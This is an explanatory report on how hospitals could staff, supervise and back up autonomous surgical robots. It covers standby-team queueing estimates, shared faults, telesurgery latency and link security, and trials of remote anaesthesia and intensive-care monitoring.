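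The standard formula telephone engineers use for how often a caller finds every line busy also applies to human teams. Let *a* be the number of calls per hour multiplied by the hours each call takes, which is 0.1 in this example. If calls arrive at random, the chance that a call finds a single team busy is *a* / (1 + *a*), or about 9%. With two teams, the chance that both are busy is (*a*²/2) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2), or about 0.5%.

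If the rooms run ten hours a day for 250 days a year, the hospital gets 250 calls. A single team would be unavailable for about 23 of them, and if there were two teams, both would be unavailable for about one.

| Standby teams | All busy if 1% of operations need help | If 5% need help | If 10% need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1% | 6% |

The result depends heavily on how reliable the robot is. Surgeons in Singapore abandoned the bone-milling robot ROBODOC in 10% of knee operations. At that rate, even three teams would miss one call in sixteen. Longer calls also make a difference. If 1% of operations needed a team and each call lasted two hours instead of one, both teams would already be busy when 1.6% of calls came in.

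Even with two standby teams, each of the 20 rooms would still need an anaesthetist and enough trained staff at the bedside to recognise an emergency and undock the robot while the surgeon is on the way, as in the table of bleeding. The hospital would save on surgeons, with two or three on standby where it now needs 20.

### One fault in every room

The calculation assumes that the robots break down independently of one another. But a power cut, a lost network or a faulty software update could stop all 20 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

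Two teams would then start on two patients while 18 waited. If each handover took an hour, the last two patients would wait nine hours. In reality the hospital would call in every surgeon it could find, and most patients could stay in a safe state for a while. But if each patient had a 10% chance of needing a surgeon to take over immediately, the chance that more than two would need one would be about one in three.

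Even rare shared faults can leave more patients without a team than separate breakdowns do. With two teams, separate breakdowns would leave about 11 calls unanswered in ten years, while a single shared fault in that time would leave 18 patients without a team.

*Portable endovascular disposable robotic assistant (PEDRA) for image-guided peripheral endovascular interventions* describes a small catheter-steering robot that failed in 5 of its first 10 cases, each time for the same reason. A fail-safe in the first production units was too sensitive to friction when the doctor moved the wire quickly, and it could disable the robot for the rest of the case. The doctors finished all five cases by hand. An updated version had no such failures in the next ten cases. At the first version's failure rate, a hospital using it in 20 rooms at once would have needed about ten teams to take over.

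Software may also explain a cluster of errors with the Hugo robot. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* reports 17 errors in 132 operations, eight of them in the first nine operations. After a major software change, there were only nine errors in the remaining 123. The team was also gaining experience, so the software may not explain all of the improvement. An update can also introduce a fault, and a hospital that installs it overnight will have that fault in every operating room by morning.

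More standby teams are an expensive defence against one fault stopping robots in several rooms. A hospital would do better to put the rooms on separate power circuits, give each robot a battery, and try an update in two rooms for several weeks before installing it in the others. Staff also need a way to move the robot away from the patient without electricity. Some robots have a manual lever for moving the cart, which helps only if people know where it is. The hospital could also limit how many robots simultaneously carry out a step that cannot wait, such as cutting an artery.

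### Keeping a skill that surgeons rarely use

If ten surgeons took turns on the two standby teams, each would answer about 25 calls a year. Many of those calls would involve a frozen screen or a difficult gallbladder and few would involve a torn artery, so a surgeon might go a year or more without treating one.

Robotic surgery is probably already reducing surgeons' experience of open operations. At the rates Mukadam and colleagues give, a surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year will switch to open surgery four to six times using ordinary keyhole surgery, but fewer than twice using a robot. Robots are also spreading into emergency work. MedTech Dive reported that after-hours operations with the da Vinci robot, such as gallbladder or appendix removals, grew by 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025 from a year earlier.

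Autonomy would leave surgeons with even less practice. Surgeons who use robots today seldom open the abdomen, but they still see the anatomy and handle the tissue in every case. A surgeon who worked only on standby would do no easy operations, only those that a robot had failed to finish.

Drills can help teams retain part of the skill. The Dresden teams trained twice on one day, and Hübler and colleagues surprised them with a third drill three to five months later. The average time from cardiac arrest to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds to 47 and then to 32. Undocking got no faster, but the teams gained time by starting sooner and moving more quickly from undocking to compressions. The share of teams that turned on the lights rose from a third in the first round to all of them in the third.

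These results are encouraging, but they come from only six teams. The teams' members changed between rounds, and everyone kept working with the robots in the meantime. A standby surgeon who had spent those months waiting might have forgotten more.

Practice seems to help with conversion to open surgery too. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a team that simulated 20 emergency conversions and cut its conversion time by 55%. Poor sequencing of tasks was the main source of errors, and slower teams also made more mistakes. Surgeons can rehearse without their whole department. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) trained surgeons in three sessions over a month, with stand-ins playing the rest of the team.

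The rest of the staff need practice as well, partly because inexperienced people cause breakdowns. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* attributes 19 of 45 reports about one joint-replacement robot to usability and human factors. *Institutional proficiency and learning curves in robotic-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes a hospital where one surgeon had no mechanical malfunctions in 50 operations with experienced assistants. Malfunctions became more common as the programme grew and newer assistants joined. Most were setup problems, which a skilled assistant can often fix. A hospital that cut its bedside staff because its robots seemed reliable could therefore have more malfunctions.

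No drill described here teaches a surgeon to find and close an artery in an abdomen full of blood, so standby surgeons have to keep operating on patients. This may require only a small share of a hospital's operations. If each of the ten standby surgeons in the example hospital needed to do 100 operations a year by hand to stay competent, they would do 1,000 of the hospital's 25,000 annual operations, or 4%. The figure of 100 is a guess, and some of those operations would have to be open surgery, because keyhole surgery gives little practice at opening an abdomen quickly.

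## Surgeons operating from a distance

The standby surgeons described so far work in the same hospital as the robot, but in telesurgery the surgeon can be in another city. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. Surgeons have since performed more than 500 remote robotic operations on people, and a randomised trial published in January 2026 found remote surgery as reliable as local robotic surgery.

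The trial is good evidence that a network can carry a surgeon's hand movements. It provides very little evidence that a distant surgeon could supervise autonomous robots, because the remote surgeon did the operating and a second surgeon was in the room with the patient.

### The trial of 72 patients

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to telesurgery or local robotic surgery. Forty patients were to have the prostate removed because of cancer, and 32 were to have part of a kidney removed because of a tumour. Surgeons in Beijing operated remotely on patients in Urumqi, Harbin, Hangzhou and Hefei, 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and surgeons in those cities operated remotely on patients in Beijing.

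An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, kept to the assigned method, and was not postponed because of a malfunction. Switching from the remote console to one in the patient's room counted as a failure, even if the patient did well.

| Measure | Telesurgery | Local robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all patients assigned | 36 of 36 (100%) | 34 of 36 (94.44%) |
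| Success, patients who stayed in the trial | 32 of 32 | 30 of 31 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 1 | 5 |
| Surgeon's workload score (lower is easier) | 29 | 48 |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 10 percentage points of success. After allowing for differences between surgeons, the team estimated that telesurgery's success rate was 2 points higher, with a 95% interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. The lower end of that interval is well within the margin.

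Only one of the two failures in the local surgery group actually happened. Equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia, and the operation succeeded three days later. The other failure must come from the statistical model the team used to fill in results for nine patients who withdrew, four from telesurgery and five from local surgery. These patients doubted the safety of Chinese-made robots and of telesurgery, and most of them chose a da Vinci robot instead.

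No operation in either group failed after it had begun, so the trial never tested the switch to the surgeon in the room. The trial was also small. Even if telesurgery failed 9% of the time, about 1 in 20 such trials would have 32 successes and no failures.

The team had no earlier randomised trial on which to base the margin, so they settled it by discussion, looking at success rates of 79.2% to 96.5% in older reports on the da Vinci. They expected about 98% success in both groups and would have accepted a rate as low as 88%, or twelve failures in 100 operations. In most failures, they expected a surgeon in the room to take over at a back-up console and continue the operation, so the same margin would be far too wide without that surgeon.

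The surgeons were also unusually experienced, each having completed more than 500 robotic operations, and one senior surgeon had instructed them all in person. The patients had a body mass index between 18 and 30 and no heart disease severe enough to rule out surgery. The surgeons knew which method they were using, so the lower workload score for telesurgery may reflect their enthusiasm for it.

### What delay does to the surgeon's hand

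Remote surgery involves two kinds of delay, and people often quote the smaller one. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) defines network latency as the time a signal takes to cross the network and return, and teleoperation latency as the time between moving the hand control and seeing the instrument move on the screen. Teleoperation latency is the delay the surgeon notices, and it is longer because computers also have to compress, decompress and display the video.

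In the BMJ trial, the average network round trip ranged from 20.1 milliseconds between Beijing and Hefei to 47.5 milliseconds between Beijing and Urumqi. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial of the same robot on 18 patients, which also measured video delays. On that trial's longest route, 2,200 kilometres, the network took 53 milliseconds, video compression and decompression took 20, and the display took another 20. If these delays add up, the total was about 93 milliseconds, not counting any delay in the robot itself.

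Video can take much longer to reach the surgeon than the network delay alone would suggest. In *A long distance telesurgical demonstration on robotic surgery phantoms over 5G*, the network round trip took 18 milliseconds, but the video took 350 milliseconds to get from the camera to the surgeon's monitor.

*Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes an experiment in which 16 medical students used a surgical simulator with delays of up to a second. The table also shows how far an instrument moving at 20 millimetres a second would travel before the surgeon saw it move.

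| Delay from hand to screen | Unseen movement | Conclusion from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 milliseconds | Under 4 mm | Ideal |
| 300 | 6 mm | Suitable |
| 400 to 500 | 8 to 10 mm | Possibly acceptable |
| 600 to 700 | 12 to 14 mm | Only for simple, low-risk procedures |
| 800 to 1,000 | 16 to 20 mm | Quite difficult |

The students rated their own performance, so the boundaries are rough. Near the main bile duct, even 6 millimetres could be too far, and a surgeon would have to slow down.

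Slowing down helps less if the delay keeps changing, a problem engineers call jitter. A surgeon can get used to a picture that is always 100 milliseconds late, but not to one that is 50 milliseconds late at one moment and 150 the next. Software can smooth out jitter by holding early data until the late data arrive, but this makes the delay longer. In *Feasibility of robotic telesurgery over wired and private 5 G networks*, a Brazilian test without patients, median jitter was 6.8 milliseconds on a wired link and 30.8 on a private 5G link. Four of the 28 participants reported some loss of control, though it isn't clear that jitter caused it.

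Lost frames are pictures that never reach the screen. In the BMJ trial, no route lost more than 1.5 frames per operation on average. At 30 frames a second, that is a twentieth of a second of video in an operation of more than two hours. Losing many frames in a row would be dangerous, because the picture would freeze while the instruments might still be following the surgeon's hands.

A link can also have too little capacity even when its delay is low. In *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance*, 13 surgical residents sewed by remote control while researchers reduced the link's capacity to as little as 3 megabits a second. The robot sent an average of 5.2 megabits a second, more than the slowest link could carry, but the network round trip still averaged 4 milliseconds. A safety monitor for the link therefore has to check capacity and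 lost data as well as delay.

### When the link fails

Remote surgery systems usually guard against a broken communication line by adding a second one. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* (Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sent every packet of data over two lines at once, with the receiver using whichever copy arrived first. If one line failed, the other was already carrying all the data. Because one line was a few milliseconds slower, the team added a buffer between the console and the robot to cover the difference in delay.

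In 16 operations on pigs, surgeons worked from 100 kilometres away over two communication lines, and a line was disconnected or restored 175 times. The surgeons reported 15 abnormalities, but none occurred when a line was disconnected or restored. In a separate task, four surgeons punctured a vein in the kidney just as one line went down. They applied pressure to the bleeding point after an average of nine seconds. One line was always working in these tests, so they don't show what happens when both fail.

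If two lines are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once only one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. But real lines may share a trench, a power supply or a wall socket, so a single fault can cut both. The BMJ trial therefore used lines from two telecommunications companies. In *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), the Japan Surgical Society also recommends using separate companies.

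A duplicate network connection may not cover the last few metres of cable. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations in São Paulo with the surgeon about 5 kilometres away. Near the end of a prostate removal, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose and cut the console off from the robot, although the network was still working. The surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the last ten minutes. In another operation the power failed briefly, and a back-up supply kept the robot running.

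The BMJ trial's one real failure also came from a damaged cable inside a hospital. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that hospitals should check their own plugs and cables as carefully as the long-distance line.

Wang, Buehler and colleagues say that if the link fails completely, the network should alert the robot and the robot should end the remote session. They require fail-safe mechanisms but leave the details to the manufacturer. As with other faults, the robot should usually hold still with the power on. The surgeon's hands may move while the link is down, and the instruments must not jump to match them when it is restored. Mori and colleagues require hospitals to confirm beforehand that losing, switching and restoring a line will not disturb the robot.

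Teams also have to decide how poor a link must be before they abandon it. In the five Brazilian operations, the remote surgeon judged this during surgery. A chest-surgery programme at the same two hospitals, described in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, set a delay limit of 200 milliseconds, above which the local surgeon would take over. Neither of its first two operations came close to the limit. An autonomous robot would need numerical limits like this one for both the link and the other conditions for conversion.

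### Securing the link

An attacker who gained access to the link between the surgeon's console and the robot could watch the operation, change the surgeon's commands, impersonate the surgeon or block the connection. Wang, Buehler and colleagues tell manufacturers to assume that this network is hostile.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data sent between the surgeon's console and the robot. The sender can also attach a code calculated from each message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match, since the command may have been altered. The console and the robot must also prove their identities to each other. Before the robot will connect, the teams at both ends can read a session code aloud over a separate channel, which helps prevent a surgeon from connecting to the wrong robot and operating on the wrong patient.

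Mori and colleagues prefer a closed network, separate from the internet and the hospital's medical records. They also want hospitals to limit who can change the robot's settings, install security updates promptly and check every USB drive for malware. The company that maintains the robot remotely needs the hospital's approval for how it connects, because an intruder could use the same connection.

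Security measures can themselves cause harm. Encryption adds delay, and wrongly rejecting a genuine surgeon mid-operation would be as bad as a broken cable. Manufacturers therefore have to check that their security causes no unacceptable delay or unexpected movement.

An attacker can flood even an encrypted connection with traffic until nothing else gets through. Backup connections and filtering help, but the last defence, as with a loose cable, is someone beside the patient who can finish the operation.

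### What the local team must be able to do

In November 2025, the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association held a conference to agree on rules for remote surgery. Panels of specialists voted on 21 recommendations, and a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery then approved them all. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, by Fong, Raptis and colleagues, presents the recommendations.

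The most important recommendation is that every remote operation should have a qualified local surgeon who can perform the procedure or control bleeding. The hospital's other needs depend on the risk.

| Requirement | High-risk operation | Low- or moderate-risk operation |
|---|---|---|
| Local surgeon | In the operating room during the critical parts | In the building and available throughout |
| Instruments for open surgery | Ready for immediate use and chosen for the case | A suitable set in the operating suite |
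| Blood | Matched to the patient and confirmed at the hospital | According to the hospital's own rules |

Both teams must also rehearse detaching the robot in an emergency, converting to open surgery because of bleeding, and responding to a lost connection, both before the programme starts and regularly afterwards. Before each operation, they agree who decides in each type of emergency. A small hospital needs a plan for transferring the patient to a larger one.

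Gallbladder removal is hard to place in the table. Fong and colleagues say it has a low risk of conversion and transfusion, but they define a high-risk operation as one with a risk above 1.5% of major bleeding that needs a transfusion. In one study they list, of almost 234,000 robotic gallbladder removals, the transfusion rate was 2.0%. Some of those transfusions probably had causes other than major bleeding, so a hospital could justify either category. The choice determines whether the local surgeon has to be in the room when the artery is cut.

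The panel backed the rule requiring a local surgeon with 92% agreement, though it rated the evidence as low quality. Several panel members work for companies that make surgical robots or hold stock options in a remote-surgery company. Those companies would probably sell more systems if hospitals didn't need a local surgeon, so the panel's support for the rule is more convincing.

Japan is stricter and does not allow telesurgery without a surgeon at the patient's hospital. Mori and colleagues leave the decision to stop to the local team. In principle, the local surgeon and hospital are also responsible for the outcome. The international panel preferred that the whole team share liability. Only 76% voted for this, below the conference's threshold of 80%, but the jury accepted it.

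### Operating compared with supervising

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) distinguishes teleoperation, in which the robot directly follows the surgeon's hand movements, from supervised autonomy, in which it carries out tasks while a surgeon watches. The surgeon's job is very different in each, even though both can use the same console and network.

A telesurgeon decides on every movement and so already knows which tube has a clip on it and what comes next. Someone supervising an autonomous robot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and then take control. If noticing and understanding the problem takes ten seconds, that is about 200 times as long as the slowest average network round trip in the BMJ trial, so a faster network would barely shorten the supervisor's response.

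The technical guidelines by Wang, Buehler and colleagues explicitly exclude robots that operate autonomously without a remote operator's control. The public also seems to distinguish between remote and autonomous surgery. BMJ Group's *Telesurgery as reliable as standard robotic surgery for some urological procedures* cites an editorial published with the trial, which said that people were willing to join trials but said "not yet" to fully autonomous surgery.

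No published study appears to have measured how long a surgeon takes to notice a failing autonomous robot and take over from it. The takeover in São Paulo is the closest clinical example, but the loose cable made the problem obvious, and the surgeon who took over was already at the bedside.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that supervision is hard because a human who decides when to step in has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. The alternative is for the robot to request help when its software is uncertain. The team tried this on a research version of the da Vinci that handled soft tissue, with real people stepping in. This approach relieves the surgeon of constant watching, but it can't help when the software is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

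Outside surgery, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared how novices and more experienced people supervised a mobile robot that got into trouble. The novices stepped in earlier, usually after an obvious sign such as the robot stalling near a wall. Experienced supervisors waited until closer to the point of failure because they knew the robot could often solve the problem by itself.

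Waiting for a robot to correct itself is sensible when it is stuck near a wall, but could be dangerous in surgery. SRT-H, the robot that clips and cuts gallbladder ducts, corrected itself about six times per operation and recovered every time. A surgeon who had watched it do so for months would learn to wait, and could intervene too late if the robot was about to cut the wrong duct. This is another reason to require approval before each cut, although a tired supervisor might approve without looking properly.

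### When a distant surgeon can take over

A remote surgeon could take over from an autonomous robot only if the arms, the camera and the link were all still working. Taking over would be enough if the software had lost track of the anatomy, because the surgeon could identify the duct on the camera image and continue by hand from the console.

A remote surgeon would not be enough for many of the breakdowns that stop robots today. In the FDA reports on surgical robots, system errors and video faults led to most of the conversions, and a remote surgeon would depend on the same computer and camera. A remote surgeon could do part of a standby team's work, but could not open the patient's abdomen, which matters most when the patient is bleeding.

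The link would also have to be ready before anyone needed it. Under the technical guidelines, the network reserves capacity for a session only if enough is available at the time of the request, so a hospital that waited for an emergency to request it might not get a connection. In the trial by Tai and colleagues, each operation used about 12.8 megabits a second. One of the 60-megabit lines in the BMJ trial could carry four such operations, so a surgeon on call for ten robots would need much more capacity, and most of it would be idle.

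The change of control needs a clear rule. Mori and colleagues require a console that can switch control between the local and remote surgeons and record each change. An autonomous robot would need the same feature, with the software as a third possible operator. Otherwise, the surgeon and the software could both move an arm at once, or each could be waiting for the other.

### How many robots one surgeon could supervise

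The BMJ trial didn't test this, because each surgeon operated on one patient at a time. It also used more surgeons per operation than ordinary robotic surgery does, with one at the distant console and another ready in the patient's room.

*Telesurgery and Robotics* describes the concept of "one-to-many" surgery, in which one surgeon operates on several patients at the same time. The nearest precedent is a series of 12 spinal operations that linked a hospital in Beijing with six others. Fong and colleagues list no adverse events in the series. A surgeon can usually pause bone surgery to attend to another patient, but often can't pause soft-tissue surgery.

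A rough calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose the surgeon looks at each robot's screen in turn for ten seconds, and each robot needs the surgeon's full attention at random times that add up to 5% of the operation, or six minutes in two hours.

| Robots | Average wait until the surgeon looks at the right screen | Chance that another robot also needs full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
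| 2 | 2.5 seconds | 5% |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 10% |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 19% |
| 10 | 41 seconds | 37% |

If one surgeon supervised ten robots, a patient losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute would lose about 135 millilitres before the surgeon looked at the screen. The surgeon would then have to work out what was happening, having last seen that screen a minute and a half earlier. More than a third of the time, the surgeon would also be needed elsewhere.

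Alarms could direct the surgeon to the right screen at once, but each false alarm would draw the surgeon's attention away from the other patients. If each of SRT-H's 17 tasks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, ten robots working at the same time would produce about four false alarms per round of ten operations.

Scheduling could help more. A robot that needs approval before a cut can usually hold still for a few minutes, so requests can queue. Staggering the dangerous steps, already a sensible precaution against shared faults, would also let the surgeon watch one robot closely while the others did work that could safely be paused. Bleeding would still start without warning, so the number of robots per surgeon would depend on how well the local teams could manage until the surgeon was free.

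The reduction in surgeons may also be smaller than it seems. If autonomous surgery followed the same rule as telesurgery, five robots in five hospitals would need a local surgeon at each hospital as well as the distant supervisor, or six surgeons for five patients. Five robots in one hospital might need fewer surgeons, because for lower-risk operations the local surgeon only has to be in the building.

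## Watching operating rooms and recovery rooms from afar

Remote monitoring, like remote surgery, requires a capable team beside the patient. Two trials with a total of more than 87,000 patients tested remote advice in operating rooms and intensive care. Local staff stayed at the bedside in both, and neither trial found that the advice helped patients. Monitoring still seems the easiest part of an operation to do remotely, because equipment already records much of the patient's condition as numbers that can be sent over a network.

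### What goes wrong as patients wake

Patients reach the recovery room before the drugs have fully worn off. A drowsy patient's tongue and soft throat tissue can fall back and block the airway. Opioids slow breathing and can stop it. A clip can slip off an artery, leftover anaesthetic can lower blood pressure, and some patients wake up confused and pull at their drips.

A blocked airway leaves the least time to respond. After a normal breath out, an adult's lungs hold roughly 2 litres of gas. If the patient has been breathing air, about 14% of that gas, or 280 millilitres, is oxygen. A resting adult uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, so the store lasts little more than a minute. Giving extra oxygen beforehand can extend this to several minutes. But it can also hide a blocked airway, as Sibert warned about Sedasys, so a remote observer may notice the problem late.

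| Problem | Rough time until serious danger | What somebody must do at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked airway | One to a few minutes | Lift the jaw, clear the throat, give oxygen through a mask |
| Breathing slowed by opioids | Minutes, sometimes longer | Rouse the patient, support the breathing, inject an antidote |
| Fast bleeding | About five minutes | Press on the wound if possible, give blood, return to surgery |
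| Slow internal bleeding | An hour or more | Examine the patient, take blood samples, call the surgeon |
| Low blood pressure | Minutes if severe | Check for bleeding, give fluid or a vasopressor |
| Confusion | Seconds if the patient is climbing out of bed | Hold and calm the patient, check the oxygen |

All six need hands in the end, but a watcher has time to be useful only with the slower ones.

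According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Postoperative cardiac arrests in recovery, critical care and ward areas* (2023), 30 of the 881 cardiac arrests reported to a British audit happened in recovery. Severe lack of oxygen was a cause in ten, major bleeding in six and a drug error in five. Reviewers thought better monitoring should have detected the deterioration in ten patients. In two of the bleeding cases, staff were slow to recognise how serious the bleeding was, and a second observer might have helped.

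A portable monitor would have helped one middle-aged patient more than a second observer in a control room. Staff moved the patient from the operating room to recovery with no monitor attached, so the observer would have been no use. Opioids slowed the patient's breathing, probably on the way, and the patient's heart stopped soon after arrival. The team restarted it, and the patient eventually went home.

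Lesser emergencies are much more common, at least where resources are short. At a hospital in Debre Markos, Ethiopia, 160 of 422 patients had at least one critical event in recovery (Misganaw, Ayenew and colleagues, 2026, *Incidence of critical events in the post-anesthesia care unit*). Hospitals like this one have the most to gain from a remote specialist but may also have the fewest staff to carry out the advice.

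### A control tower for operating rooms

The largest test of remote monitoring took place at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis between July 2019 and January 2023. Staff in an "Anesthesiology Control Tower" followed as many as 54 operating rooms at once on a dashboard. One senior anaesthetist and a research coordinator could run the tower, though up to five people could work there. With help from software that predicted complications, they reviewed the anaesthetic plans of patients who seemed at risk. They also checked alerts from the monitors. If something looked wrong, they messaged or phoned the anaesthetic staff in the room.

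In the TECTONICS trial, a computer randomly chose each day which rooms would receive this advice. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

| Outcome | Remote advice (35,302 patients) | Usual care (36,625 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
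| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium, among intensive-care patients assessed for it | 32.6% | 32.1% |

The advice changed little about patients' care, which explains much of the result. The tower reviewed a third of the patients in its group and passed on alerts about only 6%. In a sample of these contacts, staff could act on the advice in 69% of cases and followed it in 51%.

If a third of patients received advice, staff followed half of it, and following it cut a patient's risk of death by a fifth, deaths would fall by about 3%, or 21 people in a group of this size. The trial's margin of error ranged from 13% fewer deaths to 16% more, so it could easily have missed such a benefit. The trial does rule out a large effect on kidney injury, which was more common than death.

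Care at the hospital was also good to begin with. Every patient had an anaesthetic clinician in the room, senior anaesthetists supervised few rooms each, and a clinic had assessed about 90% of patients before surgery. Many of the anaesthetic staff also took turns working in the tower, and may have brought habits from there into rooms in the usual-care group.

The trial could not measure the benefit of the tower's warnings about imminent danger, which may have been its most valuable calls, because both groups received them. If a patient in the usual-care group seemed to be in such danger, for example because no anaesthetic was reaching them, tower staff called the room anyway, since withholding the warning would have been unethical. They made contact about alerts for 0.7% of that group.

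TECTONICS compared anaesthetists who had remote support with anaesthetists who didn't, so it didn't test whether a tower could replace the anaesthetist in the room. A small simulation study, *Evaluating Telemedical Supervision for Critical Anesthesia Scenarios* (Roth, 2026), came closer to testing this. Sixteen trainee anaesthetists in Aachen treated a manikin simulating a severe allergic reaction to an antibiotic. Nine could call a senior doctor into the room. The other seven could reach the doctor only through a screen, while the doctor saw the monitors and steered a ceiling camera.

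The trainees with remote help completed 91.6% of the necessary steps, and those with ordinary help completed 92.5%. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a gap of about five percentage points. Half of the trainees recognised the allergic reaction by themselves, so the senior doctor's advice mattered. The result is encouraging for remote diagnosis, particularly since the automatic dosing machines can't diagnose such a reaction. But a trainee and a nurse were at the bedside throughout to give the drugs and manage the airway.

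### Remote rounds in Brazilian intensive care

TELESCOPE, a trial in 30 intensive-care units at Brazilian public hospitals, excluded units that already had daily rounds led by their own intensive-care specialist, so good existing care can't explain its result. In half of the units, a remote specialist led a video round with the local team every weekday. Those units also received 19 treatment protocols and had monthly meetings about their performance.

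Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports results for 15,230 patients. Intensive care stays averaged 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without them, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. In the remote group, 41.6% of patients died in hospital, compared with 40.2% in the other group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

*Telecritical Care Versus Usual Care in ICU Patients* (Lantry, 2024) points out that local teams didn't have to follow the remote specialist's advice. But they accepted about three-quarters of it, a far higher rate than in St Louis, so refusal is probably not the main reason for the result.

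A more likely reason is that the remote doctors were seldom watching. They made rounds on 68% of eligible weekdays and typically spent eight minutes on each patient, which averages about four minutes a day over the whole week. Nobody watched remotely the rest of the time, so TELESCOPE tested scheduled advice rather than continuous monitoring.

Some units may also have lacked the staff or resources to benefit fully from the advice, according to Adriano Pereira, who helped lead the trial and is quoted in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024). Almost three-quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. When a remote specialist recommends taking a patient off the ventilator, someone on the unit has to be free to do it and stay nearby afterwards.

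Remote doctors might achieve more if they could give orders. *Effects of Telemedicine ICU Intervention on Care Standardization and Patient Outcomes* describes a programme in which they have full authority to intervene, respond to alerts and adjust ventilators. One earlier review credited this kind of authority with fewer deaths and shorter stays, but Lantry notes that such reviews relied mainly on retrospective studies. Hospitals that introduce remote care often improve other things at the same time, which makes before-and-after comparisons overstate the benefit of remote care.

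Observational studies of remote intensive care have had mixed results. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* cites one study of 118,990 patients in which deaths in intensive care fell by about 20% after remote care began, and another of 66,522 patients on ventilators that found no significant link between remote care and deaths in hospital. *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies, only three of them randomised. None of the three showed fewer deaths in intensive care with remote care, and one favoured ordinary care, though the evidence was very uncertain.

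A second Brazilian trial, described by Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, is testing a broader service. The remote team includes nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, with daily meetings about the sickest patients and a channel for urgent calls. The trial covers 25 units and was due to run until January 2026. Pereira and colleagues published the protocol in June 2026, before locking the data for analysis, and no results appear to be out yet.

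### Wards, where nobody is watching

The case for continuous monitoring is stronger on ordinary surgical wards, where nurses commonly check vital signs only every four hours. In an earlier study, checks at that interval missed more than 90% of episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for an hour.

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of using a wrist monitor on two wards in North Carolina. In the first method, nurses saw the readings and received alerts on their phones. If a patient's own nurse didn't respond, the alert went to other nurses and then to the unit manager. In the second method, the monitor recorded the same data but hid them unless they became extreme. The wards swapped methods about every four weeks for a year, and the analysis covered 798 older or higher-risk patients.

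Over 48 hours, the typical patient had low oxygen for 71 minutes when nurses could see the readings and for 104 minutes when they couldn't. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse were not significantly less common when nurses could see the readings. Fewer patients in that group moved to intensive care (21 against 31) and fewer died (4 against 7), but chance could explain both differences. Khanna and colleagues concede that half an hour less of low oxygen may not matter to patients. They also cite a Danish trial of 400 patients in which monitoring cut the time spent below 88% oxygen saturation by 47 minutes a day.

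Similar numbers of patients in each group received extra oxygen. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the alerts prompted smaller actions, such as waking patients, repositioning them or telling them to breathe deeply. If so, the benefit came from nurses who could reach the patients in person.

Together, the trials suggest that remote watching adds most where nobody else is watching. A recovery room that follows the British rules already has a trained person beside each patient who is not yet awake. The same patient may be less protected an hour later on the ward. The British audit recorded 31 cardiac arrests on wards, one more than in recovery, and probably missed others. Reviewers thought ten of the 31 patients had needed a unit with closer monitoring or care.

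### Too many alarms

Sensors also produce more warnings than people can act on. In the North Carolina trial, the typical patient whose readings the nurses could see spent 232 minutes out of 48 hours, or about 8% of the time, beyond at least one of the three alarm limits. If one patient's readings were unrelated to another's, someone watching 20 such patients would find at least one beyond a limit about 80% of the time. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the alerts may not have led to more treatment because of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because most alarms need no action. They could not check this because they had no reliable record of how nurses responded.

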